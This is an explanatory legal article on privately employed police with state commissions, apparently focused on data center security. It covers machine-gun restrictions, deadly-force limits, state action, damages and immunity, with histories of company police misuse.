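In Virginia, a judge may designate a conservator as a law-enforcement officer for the purposes of the state's laws on psychiatric custody and treatment. The Code of Virginia provides that this designation does not make him a qualified officer under the federal act, and the judge's order must say so. The order may not identify him as a law-enforcement officer under the state's general definition.

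The nine private police departments that Virginia validated in 2015 probably have the same difficulty, because an employer such as a theme park is not a governmental agency even if state law makes its officers law-enforcement officers. A company that sends armed officers with a shipment of servers from North Carolina to Virginia should first check both states' gun laws.

### The federal machine-gun ban

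The federal ban on machine guns covers weapons that fire more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger. A company can still arm its officers with ordinary pistols, shotguns and semiautomatic rifles if state law allows it.

Since the National Firearms Act of 1934, Congress has required owners to register machine guns and pay a tax when they transfer them. In 1986 it went further and made it a crime to transfer or possess a machine gun at all. The ban is in section 922(o) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, and it has two exceptions:

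- guns that someone lawfully possessed before May 19, 1986;
- transfers to or by, and possession "by or under the authority of", the United States, a state, or their departments, agencies or political subdivisions, such as counties and towns.

A company could in principle buy a registered gun from before the cutoff, but those guns are now at least 40 years old, and nobody can lawfully add to their number. The general requirements for a transfer include registration, federal approval and payment of the tax (*United States v. Kittson*, Ninth Circuit, 2025).

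The company would need the government exception for a new machine gun. It would argue that the state commissions the company's officers and gives them police powers, so an officer who carries a machine gun on duty possesses it "under the authority of" the state.

Courts have interpreted those words narrowly. In *United States v. Warner* (1993), police in Utah found a fully automatic pistol under Jesse Warner's car seat. Warner argued that a Utah statute allowing people to keep firearms in their vehicles gave him the state's authority. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit disagreed, holding that the exception covers federal and state agents "acting in an official capacity" and that extending it to private citizens would essentially eliminate the ban.

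A commissioned officer has a better case than Warner did. The state has given him police duties as well as permission to have a gun, and he acts officially when he arrests someone. But the Tenth Circuit also relied on a test from an earlier case, *Farmer v. Higgins*, which requires the government to authorize possession for the benefit of "governmental entities". An officer who guards a data center might fail that test because his work mainly benefits its owner.

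Daniel Kittson failed the same test. He arranged the sale of a World War II-era Russian machine gun to an undercover federal agent, then argued that he had transferred the gun to the United States, which the exception allows. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in December 2025 and noted that every federal appeals court to examine the exception had read it narrowly.

Judge Lawrence VanDyke dissented, arguing that the exception for transfers is worded differently from the one for possession, which most of the earlier cases concerned. Even if he is right, a company needs to possess its guns as well as acquire them, so it would still have to satisfy the possession exception.

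Some private companies lawfully hold new machine guns. According to ATF's *Transferring Machine Guns Between Qualified Licensees* (2026), manufacturers may stockpile them for later sale to government entities, and licensed dealers may hold samples that a government entity has asked them to demonstrate. (ATF, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, enforces the federal gun laws.) But these businesses hold the guns to supply a government, which a data center's security force does not do.

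### How ATF treats private and tribal police

ATF's guidance on comparable forces is unfavorable to company police. *Details on Sales of Firearms to Non-Government Law Enforcement Entities*, a trade magazine article by Hausman, summarizes a seminar that ATF officials gave in 2004. The officials explained that a buyer using the government exception must itself be a federal, state or local government agency and must be obtaining the guns for officials with authority to act as peace officers.

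A company police agency may meet the requirement about peace officers, but it is not a government agency. The officials said that ATF could not approve transfers of machine guns and other weapons covered by the National Firearms Act to private railroads or private universities. That comes close to answering whether company police agencies can receive these weapons, because both kinds of employer can have officers with state commissions. However, the article only reports a talk, and a court would not have to follow it.

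ATF's *NFA Transfers to Tribal Police Departments* (2006), a letter the agency still publishes, gives company police a stronger argument. It explains that Native American tribes are not part of the federal government or any state, so their police generally cannot have machine guns made since the 1986 cutoff. But if the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs deputizes tribal officers, ATF treats them as federal law enforcement officers, and their department can have the guns. The department must keep at least one officer with a federal commission, and must dispose of the guns immediately if all the commissions lapse.

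This shows that ATF will sometimes accept an officer's commission when the employer does not qualify. The letter also notes that some state and local agencies may be able to deputize tribal police. A company might therefore argue that ATF should also accept a state commission or deputization by a sheriff for its guards.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Company police serve an employer and its clients rather than a public community, as tribal police do. The federal commission also makes tribal officers federal officers for the purposes of the gun laws, while North Carolina's Department of Justice does not regard company police as officers "of the State" under one of the state's assault statutes. That statute does not concern machine guns, but the department's view would not help a company trying to persuade ATF that the state backs its officers' possession of the weapons.

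A cooperative police chief could not easily solve the problem by buying the guns himself. In a case about the police department in Adair, reproduced by FindLaw, a federal appeals court explained that the purchase paperwork must identify the government agency that will use the gun "within the scope of its official duties". Guarding a company's building on a private shift would be hard to describe as one of the agency's official duties.

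The state itself might try to transfer machine guns to the company, because the exception covers transfers "by" a state. The *SB 1071 Legal Fact Sheet* from Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights advocacy group, argues that no reported court opinion deals with this wording. The company would take a serious risk by relying on it. The Ninth Circuit reads the exception as requiring a benefit to a government, for transfers as well as possession.

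In May 2026, ATF proposed simpler paperwork for dealers who demonstrate machine guns to public agencies. The proposal would define a "government entity" as the United States, a state, or one of their departments, agencies or subdivisions, and does not mention private police. Violations can lead to prison, as they did for Kittson, who received 27 months for his part in selling one gun. A company should therefore assume that its officers cannot have new machine guns unless ATF approves them in writing.

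Short-barreled rifles and domestically made silencers are easier to obtain. According to Hausman, the officials said federal contractors could have them if they bought them within their own state and paid the transfer tax.

### When an officer may fire

The Fourth Amendment limits the force that police may use to stop or arrest someone. The same limit applies to a company's officer whenever his conduct counts as state action.

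The leading case on shooting a fleeing suspect is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). Two Memphis police officers answered a burglary call one night in 1974. One of them, Elton Hymon, went behind the house and saw Edward Garner crouching beside a six-foot fence. By flashlight he could see Garner's face and hands, and he was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. Hymon told him to halt. When Garner started to climb the fence, Hymon thought he would get away and shot him in the back of the head. Garner, who had taken ten dollars and a purse, died in the hospital.

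Tennessee law let an officer use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled after a warning. In *Tennessee v. Garner*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this law was unconstitutional when it was used to justify killing an unarmed, nondangerous suspect. Killing a suspect is a seizure, so the Fourth Amendment requires it to be reasonable, and the Court found it unreasonable to kill such a suspect to prevent escape.

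An officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if the suspect would otherwise get away and the officer has probable cause to think him a threat of serious physical harm, either to the officer or to someone else. The officer may have probable cause if the suspect threatens the officer with a weapon or has apparently committed a crime that involved inflicting or threatening such harm. The officer must give a warning if possible.

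Tennessee relied heavily on the historical common-law rule that officers could kill any fleeing felon who could not otherwise be caught. The justices replied that this rule came from a time when nearly every felony carried the death penalty and police did not have handguns. They also doubted that modern police needed it. In one survey, only 7.5 percent of departmental and municipal policies explicitly allowed deadly force against any felon.

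*Graham v. Connor* (1989) requires any force used during a stop or arrest to be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. Courts consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. An officer's sincere fear does not justify a shot if a reasonable officer in his position would not have fired.

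In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court judging an officer's use of force must consider the whole encounter. Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and, about two seconds later, fired the first of two shots, killing him. The lower courts ruled for Felix because they considered only those two seconds, when he was clinging to the car and could reasonably have feared for his life.

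The justices unanimously rejected that approach. A court must consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events, although the moment of the shot will often matter most. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether the shooting was lawful or how a court should treat an officer who helped create the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car.

Earlier events could strengthen or weaken a data center guard's case for using force. Suppose a man in a corridor reaches into his jacket. The guard has more reason to expect a weapon if he has just heard over the radio that the man stabbed someone at the gate, and less if he checked the man in an hour ago as an electrician.

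### Virginia's stricter rule

States can limit their officers more tightly than the Constitution does. Under the Code of Virginia's *Law-Enforcement Officer Conduct During an Arrest or Detention*, a law-enforcement officer may use deadly force only if he meets all four of these conditions:

- He reasonably believes that it is immediately necessary to protect himself or someone else, other than the person he is using it against, from serious injury or death.
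- He has warned the person that he will use deadly force, if a warning is feasible.
- His actions are reasonable in all the circumstances.
- He has exhausted all other options, or they do not reasonably suit the situation.

A court must also consider whether the officer tried to calm the person, took cover or waited for backup, and whether he intentionally did anything that made a deadly confrontation more likely. Virginia law therefore partly addresses the question that *Barnes* left open. The same chapter allows neck holds and shooting at moving vehicles only when immediately necessary to protect someone from death or serious injury. An officer may fire beanbag rounds and similar projectiles only when necessary to protect someone from injury.

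These limits matter to special conservators because of one clause in the statute on their appointment. A judge's order that gives a conservator the power to arrest may also let him use "up to the same amount of force" that a public officer could use in a lawful arrest. The clause does not cover a conservator whose order does not include arrest authority, or one who makes an arrest outside the area his order allows.

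The clause also limits conservators' use of force, since it gives them no power to shoot a suspect whom a city police officer could not lawfully shoot.

The chapter on police conduct requires an officer who sees a colleague using excessive force to intervene if he can, and to help anyone who is hurt. It may not apply to conservators in every respect, because it regulates "law-enforcement officers" and a conservator's order may not identify him as one under the state's general definition. A company with armed conservators should put both duties in its own policy either way.

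### An unarmed thief with a storage device

Suppose a commissioned officer sees a man take a storage device that holds a model's weights from a server hall. The man is now running for a gap in the fence. His hands are visible, and he has threatened nobody.

The officer may chase the thief and use reasonable, non-deadly force to stop him, such as grabbing his arm or tackling him. If the thief gets through the fence, the officer may follow him if the law or the officer's court order allows pursuit. The officer can also radio a description to colleagues and the public police.

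The officer may not shoot. The case closely resembles *Garner*, except that the thief stole a storage device instead of a purse, and the device's higher value does not make the thief dangerous. The shooting would also fail Virginia's test, because nobody needs protection from an immediate threat of death or serious injury.

The possibility that someone could use a stolen model to cause serious harm is a weak argument for treating these weights differently. *Garner* allows an officer to consider threats to other people, but he needs probable cause to believe that this suspect poses a threat of serious physical harm. A guard watching a man run with a storage device will rarely know who wants it, whether the files are usable, or what anyone plans to do with them. Any injury would also depend on several later decisions, possibly by other people. The argument is weaker still in Virginia, where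 the force must be *immediately* necessary.

The commission doesn't change this result. It gives the officer power to arrest the thief and to use reasonable force in doing so, but *Garner* held that the power to arrest a felon doesn't include the power to kill him just because he runs. A more permissive state law would not remove this constitutional limit, since Hymon was acting under a Tennessee statute when he shot Garner. In a state that gave private owners more freedom to defend property, a commission could even leave a guard less free to shoot than before, because he would now be acting as an officer.

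Suppose instead that the thief beat a technician with a metal bar to get the device, then dropped the bar and ran. Because the crime involved serious violence, *Garner* might allow the officer to shoot if there was no other way to prevent the escape and the officer gave a warning where feasible. Virginia's rule would probably still forbid shooting unless the thief remained an immediate danger to someone. A Virginia conservator who followed company instructions copied from *Garner* alone could therefore break state law.

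If the thief reaches a car, the officer should not fire at it just to stop it. The officer also should not stand in its path, since that could put him in the danger he later cites as his reason for shooting.

### An armed intruder advancing on staff

Suppose a man with a long knife enters a loading bay and walks quickly toward two technicians who have no way out. A commissioned officer draws his pistol, identifies himself and orders the man to drop the knife. The man keeps coming and is a few steps from the technicians.

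The officer may fire because the man poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury, which makes deadly force reasonable under *Graham*. In Virginia, the officer can also cite his warning, the man's refusal to give up a deadly weapon, and the lack of time to try anything else. If the technicians could have locked themselves behind a door, or the man had stopped 50 feet away to talk, the officer would find it harder to show that he had no other reasonable option.

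An ordinary armed guard could usually fire lawfully here too, because self-defense law lets private people protect others from an imminent deadly attack, although the details vary by state. The commission matters more once the danger has passed. If the man drops the knife and backs away with his hands up, the officer no longer has a reason to shoot but can arrest him and use reasonable force to handcuff him.

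## Constitutional duties, lawsuits and immunity

A commissioned officer who locks a visitor in an office for no good reason may violate the Fourth Amendment if his conduct counts as state action, and the visitor could then sue him, and perhaps the company, under Section 1983. An ordinary guard who does the same thing may commit false imprisonment, but he does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

Courts decide whether a commissioned officer's conduct is state action by looking at the powers the state gave him and whether he was using them at the time, so holding a commission does not make everything he does state action.

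### The paint shack and the carousel

In *Williams v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Miami private detective hired by a lumber company to find out who was stealing from it. Williams held a special police officer's card from the city and had taken an oath. Over three days, he and others took four men to a paint shack on the company's premises and beat them with a rubber hose, a sash cord and other implements until each confessed. Williams flashed his badge, and a regular policeman was there because his superior had sent him to lend authority.

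Prosecutors used a federal law, now 18 U.S.C. 242, that makes it a crime to willfully violate someone's constitutional rights "under color of" law. The maximum prison sentence was then one year. Today it is ten years if the victim suffers bodily injury, and longer if the victim dies.

The justices held that a person acts under color of law when he misuses power that he has only because state law gave it to him. Williams had at least the semblance of a policeman's power and had asserted it during the interrogations. He acted under color of law even though he was working for a private client, and the majority noted that private guards commonly had police powers.

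The U.S. Supreme Court set out a broader rule in *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964). Glen Echo, a private amusement park near Washington, excluded Black visitors. In June 1960, five young Black protesters with tickets sat on its carousel. Francis Collins, the park's deputized guard, reported them to the manager, who told him to arrest them if they would not leave. Collins, wearing a deputy sheriff's badge, gave them five minutes to leave and then arrested them for trespassing. A Maryland court fined them $100 each.

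Maryland's highest court upheld the convictions. It reasoned that Collins could have made the same arrests as a park employee, and that the state was no more involved than if the park had called a regular officer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that when a person has state authority and purports to act under it, his action is state action, even if he could have done the same thing as a private citizen and state law did not authorize it. Because Collins was enforcing segregation, the state was enforcing it too, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

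Under this rule, the Constitution still binds a North Carolina company officer who stops a driver outside his territory, even though he has exceeded his commission. A company also cannot use a commissioned officer to enforce a rule that the state could not enforce itself, such as one that excludes visitors because of their race.

The three dissenting justices accepted that Collins had acted as a deputy but thought the state's involvement was the same as if police headquarters had sent a regular officer. Justice Tom Clark, who joined the majority, said the case might have been different if an employee with no police powers had ordered the protesters out and the police had come only later, with a warrant. A company that wants to keep an ordinary dispute private therefore has some reason to let an uncommissioned manager handle it first.

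### Two guards in Chicago

Neither case settled how much police power a guard needs before his conduct counts as the state's. In 1978 the Supreme Court expressly left open whether private police perform a public function. Lower courts have mostly used the public function test, which treats a private person as a state actor when he exercises a power that has traditionally belonged only to the state, such as running elections.

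Oscar Byles worked for a private contractor, guarding the lobby of a public housing building in Chicago. In August 1992 he shot Melvin Wade in the groin during an altercation at the security checkpoint. Byles carried a handgun and could use deadly force in self-defense. He could also arrest trespassers and hold them until the police came, but his employer did not let him chase anyone beyond the lobby.

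In *Wade v. Byles* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, held that Byles was not a state actor. Police had traditionally used all of his powers, but private people had them too. The government contract and the publicly owned building did not make him a state actor either. The housing authority had its own police force with full powers, and Byles was not part of it. The court added that Wade might still have an ordinary injury claim.

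In *Payton v. Presbyterian-St. Luke's Med. Ctr* (1999), the Seventh Circuit considered the case of two hospital guards whom Chicago had licensed as special police officers. A city ordinance gave them the powers of regular patrol officers at their posts and required them to follow the police department's rules. William Payton said they had knocked him down, beaten him and handcuffed him without provocation. A judge later acquitted him of the charges the hospital's side had brought.

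The trial court dismissed Payton's federal claims before hearing any evidence because it thought *Williams* required something more than special police status, such as flashing a badge during a beating. The Seventh Circuit reinstated the suit. In its view, a privately employed special officer with full police powers was legally no different from a regular Chicago officer, so his victims should have the same right to sue.

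Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed with the result but warned that the claim could still fail if the evidence showed that the hospital had kept the guards' duties very narrow. The Seventh Circuit rejected a claim on similar grounds in *Johnson v. LaRabida Children's Hospital* (2004), reaching the same result as in *Wade*. The plaintiff relied on a guard's appointment under the same ordinance, but the hospital's guards had no guns, could only patrol and eject people, and had to call the police if someone became hostile.

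### A five-cent token in Detroit

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, reached opposite results in two cases against the same Detroit casino. The guards in one case had a license that carried arrest power, but there was no evidence that the guards in the other had one.

In August 2001, 72-year-old Stella Romanski picked up a five-cent token that someone had left in a slot machine at the MotorCity Casino. The casino called this "slot-walking" and had an unposted rule against it. Four employees surrounded her. One of them, Marlene Brown, took her to a small windowless room, accused her of stealing the token and removed a nickel from her winnings. The casino photographed her and banned her for six months. Brown also followed her into the restroom and waited outside the stall.

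The Sixth Circuit held in *Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment, L.L.C.* (2005) that Brown, a casino security officer, was a state actor because her license as a private security police officer gave her a public officer's arrest powers while on duty at the casino. The power to arrest for any offense traditionally belonged to the state alone. Private people have long had the right to detain a suspected thief, so a shopkeeper who has that right is not a state actor because of it.

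The casino made three arguments against this:

- The guards' powers stopped at the property line, as Byles's had stopped at the lobby door. The court replied that Brown had full arrest power across the whole site, whereas Byles had little power anywhere.
- Casino policy did not let the guards use their arrest power. The court found nothing in the record to support this, and the jury had found that Brown did arrest Romanski.
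- Brown was only protecting the casino's interests, as a shopkeeper might. The court answered that the casino employed her as a security police officer and that she was on duty in that role.

Judge Jerome Farris dissented. He thought the limits on place, hours and uniform made the guards' powers quite different from those of public police. Even if Brown had full arrest power, he would have required proof that she used it on Romanski. In a petition by Goldstein (2006), the casino asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review whether the ruling departed from the Court's earlier decisions on state action, but the justices declined to take the case.

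Farris had a point about proof, since *Griffin* requires an officer to purport to act under his authority as well as to possess it. But Brown had shown a badge, carried handcuffs and, by her own account, called herself a "security police officer". That is probably enough to satisfy *Griffin* without holding that an on-duty officer is always a state actor.

In the Sixth Circuit case *Lindsey v. Detroit Entertainment, LLC* (2007), the casino had detained seven people, six for picking up tokens or credits and the seventh because a companion had found one. Guards took them to a locked room and held some for several hours, by their account. Their treatment was arguably worse than Romanski's, but their constitutional claims failed because they could not show that the guards who held them had the license. Without it, the guards had only the powers of ordinary citizens. Even heavy state regulation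 of casinos was not enough to make the guards' conduct state action.

One of the seven, William Slaten, may have dealt with a licensed guard, because the casino had begun licensing some staff by then. He lost as well, because he did not obtain the casino's information about whether the guard was licensed. Anyone suing over a guard's conduct should find out early whether the guard had a commission or a similar license.

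*Romanski* probably also applies to North Carolina's company police and South Carolina's licensed guards, who have similarly broad arrest powers on the property they protect. The Sixth Circuit cited similar decisions about railroad and campus police. It also cited the Smithfield Packing case, in which the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and the Carolinas remarked that people associate the police with arrest more than with any other function. A Virginia conservator whose court order gives him no arrest authority would have a stronger argument that he is like Byles.

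In *Nelson v. Scott* (2025), the Sixth Circuit found that the plaintiffs had not shown that towing businesses became state actors merely by failing to stop a city official from making a "citizen's arrest".

### Searches and questioning

Suppose a guard at a data center stops a departing contractor, searches his bag without permission and finds a stolen storage device. If the guard is an ordinary employee acting on his own, prosecutors can usually use the device as evidence, because the Fourth Amendment does not apply to private searches.

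This is true even when the guard had no good reason to search. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Green*, a private guard at a public housing project subdued a man in the laundry room, took a gun from him and called the police. The trial court found that the guard had no reasonable cause to stop or search the man. Prosecutors could still use the gun, because the guard worked only for a contractor and was not an agent of the police.

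If a commissioned officer searches the contractor's bag in the same way, a court may exclude the evidence and the contractor may sue the officer. The company can reduce both risks by making bag checks a written condition of entry, because a search needs no warrant if the person freely consents to it. The person may still later dispute how much he agreed to.

Before questioning a suspect in custody, police must give *Miranda* warnings, which tell him that he has the right to stay silent and to have a lawyer. In *City of Grand Rapids v. Impens* (1982), the Michigan Supreme Court held that private security officers did not have to give these warnings to a suspected shoplifter whom they had asked to come to their office. The court reasoned that licensing guards did not involve the state enough to require the warnings.

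The Sixth Circuit distinguished that case in *Romanski* because nobody had arrested the shoplifter, and anyone may question a person who is free to leave. A commissioned officer should therefore give the warnings before questioning someone he has arrested. If he does not, a court may exclude the suspect's answers. The suspect probably cannot win damages for the missing warning alone, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022) that it is not enough by itself to support a Section 1983 suit.

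Under the Code of Virginia, a judge's order appointing a conservator must require him to comply with the federal and state constitutions. A conservator who searches people unlawfully may therefore breach the order, which could be grounds for revoking his appointment, even if a federal court would treat him as a private person under the state action test.

### Who pays when an officer breaks the law

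A person who wins a Section 1983 case can collect damages from the officer, but a guard on an hourly wage may have little money, so the injured person will usually want to collect from the guard's employer.

In Romanski's case, the jury awarded her $279.05 in compensation, including $9.05 for the token and lunch ticket the casino had taken. To punish the defendants, it added punitive damages of $500 against Brown and $875,000 against the casino. The Sixth Circuit thought $875,000 was too much for a case with no physical injury, criminal charge or trial, and told Romanski to accept $600,000 or have a new trial on damages. It allowed that much because the casino was taking in nearly $1 million a day, and a small award would not have deterred it.

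The judges also faulted the casino for sending someone with police powers to handle a matter involving a nickel, when an ordinary guard could have explained the rule. A company that employs both should reserve its commissioned officers for suspected crimes.

Private employers are more exposed to punitive damages than cities are. In *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that cities are immune from punitive damages under Section 1983. A plaintiff who wins a Section 1983 case can usually recover lawyers' fees too, so even a suit over a small loss can be worth bringing.

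One possible defense for a company comes from the law on cities. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city is not liable under Section 1983 just because it employs someone who violates a person's rights. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply the same requirement to private companies.

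Some judges doubt that companies should have this defense. In *Shields v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2014), the Seventh Circuit followed its earlier decisions allowing it but questioned them at length. *Monell* relied on the history of the 1871 law behind Section 1983 and on Congress's worries about imposing liability on local governments. Those worries do not apply to a corporation, which is ordinarily liable for wrongs its employees commit on the job. The critics' argument is stronger, but companies can still use the defense in most of the country.

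The defense would not always succeed. The casino in *Romanski* did not raise it on appeal, and might have lost if it had, because the casino had its own rule against slot-walking, a supervisor decided to ban Romanski, and the detentions in *Lindsey* suggest a regular practice. If a data center instructed its officers to detain everyone they found without a badge and question them for an hour, that instruction would be the policy a plaintiff needs.

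State law gives the injured person another way to sue the company. An employer is ordinarily liable for wrongs, such as false imprisonment or battery, that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that a company policy caused them. But a company might argue that its guard stopped working for it and started working for the state when he made an arrest.

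Under Virginia's statute, a conservator's appointment does not relieve his employer of liability for wrongful acts within the scope of his employment. In North Carolina, the company police act's section on penalties "does not relieve" a company police agency from civil liability for what its officers do in "exercising or attempting to exercise" their powers. Read literally, this only prevents the agency from claiming that the act's criminal penalties and injunctions replace lawsuits. A plaintiff would still have to establish liability under ordinary North Carolina law. The word "attempting" should help the plaintiff if the officer never had the power he tried to use, for example because he was outside his territory.

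A company should also check whether its insurance covers intentional acts. North Carolina requires cover only for negligence, so a policy that meets only the legal minimum may not pay claims over arrests or beatings, which are usually intentional. Virginia requires professional liability cover for any activity within a conservator's duties, which seems broader.

Public authorities that grant commissions may also worry about lawsuits. Godec (1987), in *Public Liability for Privately Employed Security Personnel*, warned Colorado's public bodies that they could be liable for misconduct by private security staff with whom they had close links. A North Carolina statute protects the attorney general and his employees from liability for how they run the program and for what the officers and agencies do, so the company cannot expect the state to help pay for a lawsuit.

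### Whether a company's officer gets qualified immunity

A company's officer cannot count on the qualified immunity that often protects a city officer. Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions point in different directions.

In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a prisoner said that two guards at a privately run Tennessee prison had injured him by making his restraints too tight. The Court refused, five to four, to give the guards qualified immunity. It found no firm tradition of immunity for private prison guards and thought they needed it less than public employees do. Immunity exists partly to keep officials from becoming too timid, but a prison company with timid guards can lose its contract to a competitor. The company can also buy insurance and reward good work with higher pay.

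The majority limited its ruling to cases like this one, in which a private firm takes on a large, long-term task for profit with little direct government supervision. It did not decide whether private defendants might have a separate good-faith defense.

*Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) had the opposite outcome. A California city suspected that a firefighter on sick leave was working on his house, and hired a private lawyer, Steve Filarsky, to help investigate. The firefighter sued over an order to bring building materials out of his home for inspection. The justices unanimously held that Filarsky could claim immunity. When Congress passed the law behind Section 1983 in 1871, governments relied heavily on private and part-time help, and courts did not reserve immunity for full-time public servants. Filarsky was also working closely with city employees who had immunity, so without it he might have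 faced the suit alone.

The Seventh Circuit applied *Filarsky* to private guards in *Meadows v. Rockford Housing Authority* (2017). A housing authority's administrator had told a security company's guards to change the locks on a tenant's apartment, and the tenant sued. The trial judge asked the parties to address whether immunity covers a guard acting "at the direct behest of a public agency" (Seventh Circuit, *Meadows*). The appeals court agreed that the guards were immune because a government supervisor had given the order (Illinois State Bar Association, *Meadows v. Rockford Housing Authority*, 2017).

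A company police officer on an ordinary shift looks more like the guards in *Richardson*. His employer is usually a business, decides for itself where he patrols, and in North Carolina must insure against claims. No public official directs his arrests. He has a stronger claim to immunity when he temporarily assists a sheriff at the sheriff's request, because he is then doing government work under government instructions, like the guards in *Meadows*.

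A privately paid police officer has a historical argument that prison guards lacked. North Carolina first authorized railroad police in 1871, the year of the federal law, so he could use this history to show that privately paid police were familiar at the time. He would still have to show that courts then gave them immunity.

An officer who had probable cause for an arrest may not need immunity. In *Tsao v. Desert Palace, Inc* (2012), as summarized by Willamette Law Online, the Ninth Circuit held that a Las Vegas casino had acted under color of state law. The plaintiff's constitutional claim still failed because the security guard and a police officer had probable cause to search and detain her. A company should still budget for a trial, because a dispute about probable cause may have to go to a jury, as Romanski's did, while immunity often ends a case early.

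### Police powers for religious colleges

The Constitution also limits which private bodies a state may give police powers to. The First Amendment bars government from establishing a religion. In *Larkin v. Grendel's Den* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a Massachusetts law that let churches veto liquor licenses for nearby premises. The law gave religious bodies a governmental power with no effective guarantee that they would use it for secular purposes.

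The North Carolina Supreme Court applied this reasoning to campus police in *State v. Pendleton* (1994). An officer from Campbell University, a Baptist school, had arrested a driver for impaired driving. The court treated Campbell as a religious institution and held that the state could not delegate police power to it, even without evidence that the officer had favored Baptists.

In *State v. Yencer* (2011), the same court allowed an impaired-driving prosecution that began with an arrest by a Davidson College officer. Davidson has ties to the Presbyterian Church, and the state's court of appeals had thought *Pendleton* required it to rule for the driver. The supreme court disagreed, as it regarded Davidson as a place of mainly secular education. It also relied on the safeguards in the Campus Police Act of 2005, under which officers meet state standards and the attorney general certifies their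 agencies.

*Yencer* distinguished *Pendleton* without overruling it, so the outcome depends on how religious the institution is and how closely the state controls its officers. In 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the test used in *Yencer* in favor of one based on history, but it did not overrule *Larkin*.

None of this would prevent a secular company from having its own police. But a driver arrested by company police in the parking lot of a church-run hospital could raise the same objection as Pendleton.

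## Misuse, oversight and the dispute over expanding these powers

Several states and cities have had to decide whether private employers should have officers with police powers at all. Pennsylvania abolished its industrial police after decades of complaints, and Boston withdrew most of its special officers' powers in 2021. By contrast, Maryland's legislature opened commissions to security guard agencies in December 2025, overriding the governor's veto.

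### Pennsylvania's Coal and Iron Police

In 1865, Pennsylvania let railroads employ their own police. A year later it extended the law to the owners of coal mines, furnaces and rolling mills. Companies chose and paid the officers, and the governor issued their commissions for a dollar each, with little checking of who they were.

Many miners rented their houses from the company and bought their food at its store. During a strike, the Coal and Iron Police could evict a miner's family, escort his replacement to work and arrest the miner if he objected. The governor had commissioned these officers to keep the peace, but they worked for the company the miners were striking against.

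Pennsylvania created a state police force in 1905, three years after a long strike in the hard-coal region, but company police continued to operate. In February 1929, officers employed by the Pittsburgh Coal Company beat a miner named John Barkoski to death, and the public outcry led the legislature to tighten the rules on industrial police that year.

Governor Gifford Pinchot went further in 1931 by refusing to renew the commissions or issue new ones. This effectively ended the force, and formal repeal followed in 1935.

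Pinchot needed no new law to remove the officers' powers, because every officer depended on a commission from the governor. Earlier governors had the same authority but mostly kept issuing commissions. The power to withdraw a commission protects the public only if the official who holds it is willing to offend the employer who requested the commission. North Carolina's present act depends less on that willingness, since it requires the attorney general to revoke or suspend commissions in certain cases.

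### The slaughterhouse at Tar Heel

Smithfield Packing opened a hog slaughterhouse in Tar Heel, North Carolina, in 1992. The United Food and Commercial Workers union tried to organize the plant but lost elections in 1994 and 1997. The company's security chief, Daniel Priest, was also a deputized officer of the county sheriff.

A confrontation after the vote count in August 1997 ended with the arrest of two union supporters, John Rene Rodriguez and Rayshawn Ward. They sued Priest and the company under Section 1983, and a jury found for them.

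Smithfield had put Priest, a deputy, in charge of its security during a bitter labor dispute. In *Rodriguez v. Smithfield Packing Co.* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit accepted that he had acted under color of state law, but it reversed the judgment against the company because the plaintiffs had not shown that a company policy or custom caused the violation.

Labor law was more effective, though very slow. In December 2004, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that supervises union elections, found that Smithfield had unlawfully threatened, questioned and fired union supporters, and ordered a new election. A federal appeals court upheld the board in 2006. The union won the new election in December 2008, more than 11 years after the election it replaced.

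By the time of the board's ruling, Smithfield had replaced the borrowed deputy's badge with a company police force, which it set up in 2000 under North Carolina's Company Police Act. In November 2003, cleaners employed by a contractor at the plant walked out. The labor board's lawyers later accused the company police of assaulting workers, threatening them with arrest by immigration authorities and having some of them falsely arrested. The company gave up its police force in 2005.

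The accusations from 2003 count against the view that better training would solve the problem, because North Carolina already held company police to the same minimum standards as other officers. Even if a recruit course teaches an officer when he may arrest a striker, it cannot make him indifferent to what his employer wants during a strike.

### Alonzo Smith

On November 1, 2015, two special police officers employed by a private security company handcuffed Alonzo Smith, 27, at an apartment complex in southeast Washington, D.C. City police officers who answered a call found him unresponsive, and he died.

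The medical examiner ruled the death a homicide. He had suffered sudden cardiac death, with acute cocaine toxicity, while the officers were restraining him, and pressure on his torso contributed. A homicide ruling means that another person's actions contributed to the death, not that anyone committed a crime. Federal prosecutors, who handle serious crimes in the District, did not charge the officers.

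The city released body camera video from the public officers who came to the scene, but they arrived too late to record how the encounter began. This made the private officers' own account more important, which is a good reason to require body cameras on anyone with the power to arrest.

Smith's death also raises the question of whether officers receive enough training. The District's current rules cover arrest, search, the D.C. Code and the use of force in 16 hours of initial training. Restraining a man who is agitated and intoxicated is among the most dangerous things an officer does without a weapon, and an officer probably cannot learn to do it safely in only part of those 16 hours.

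### Who can see the arrest reports

If a city officer makes a questionable arrest, a reporter can usually request the incident report under the state's public records law. Those laws generally cover government bodies, so a private employer can argue that its police reports belong to the company. Two state supreme courts have considered that argument in cases about private universities and reached opposite results.

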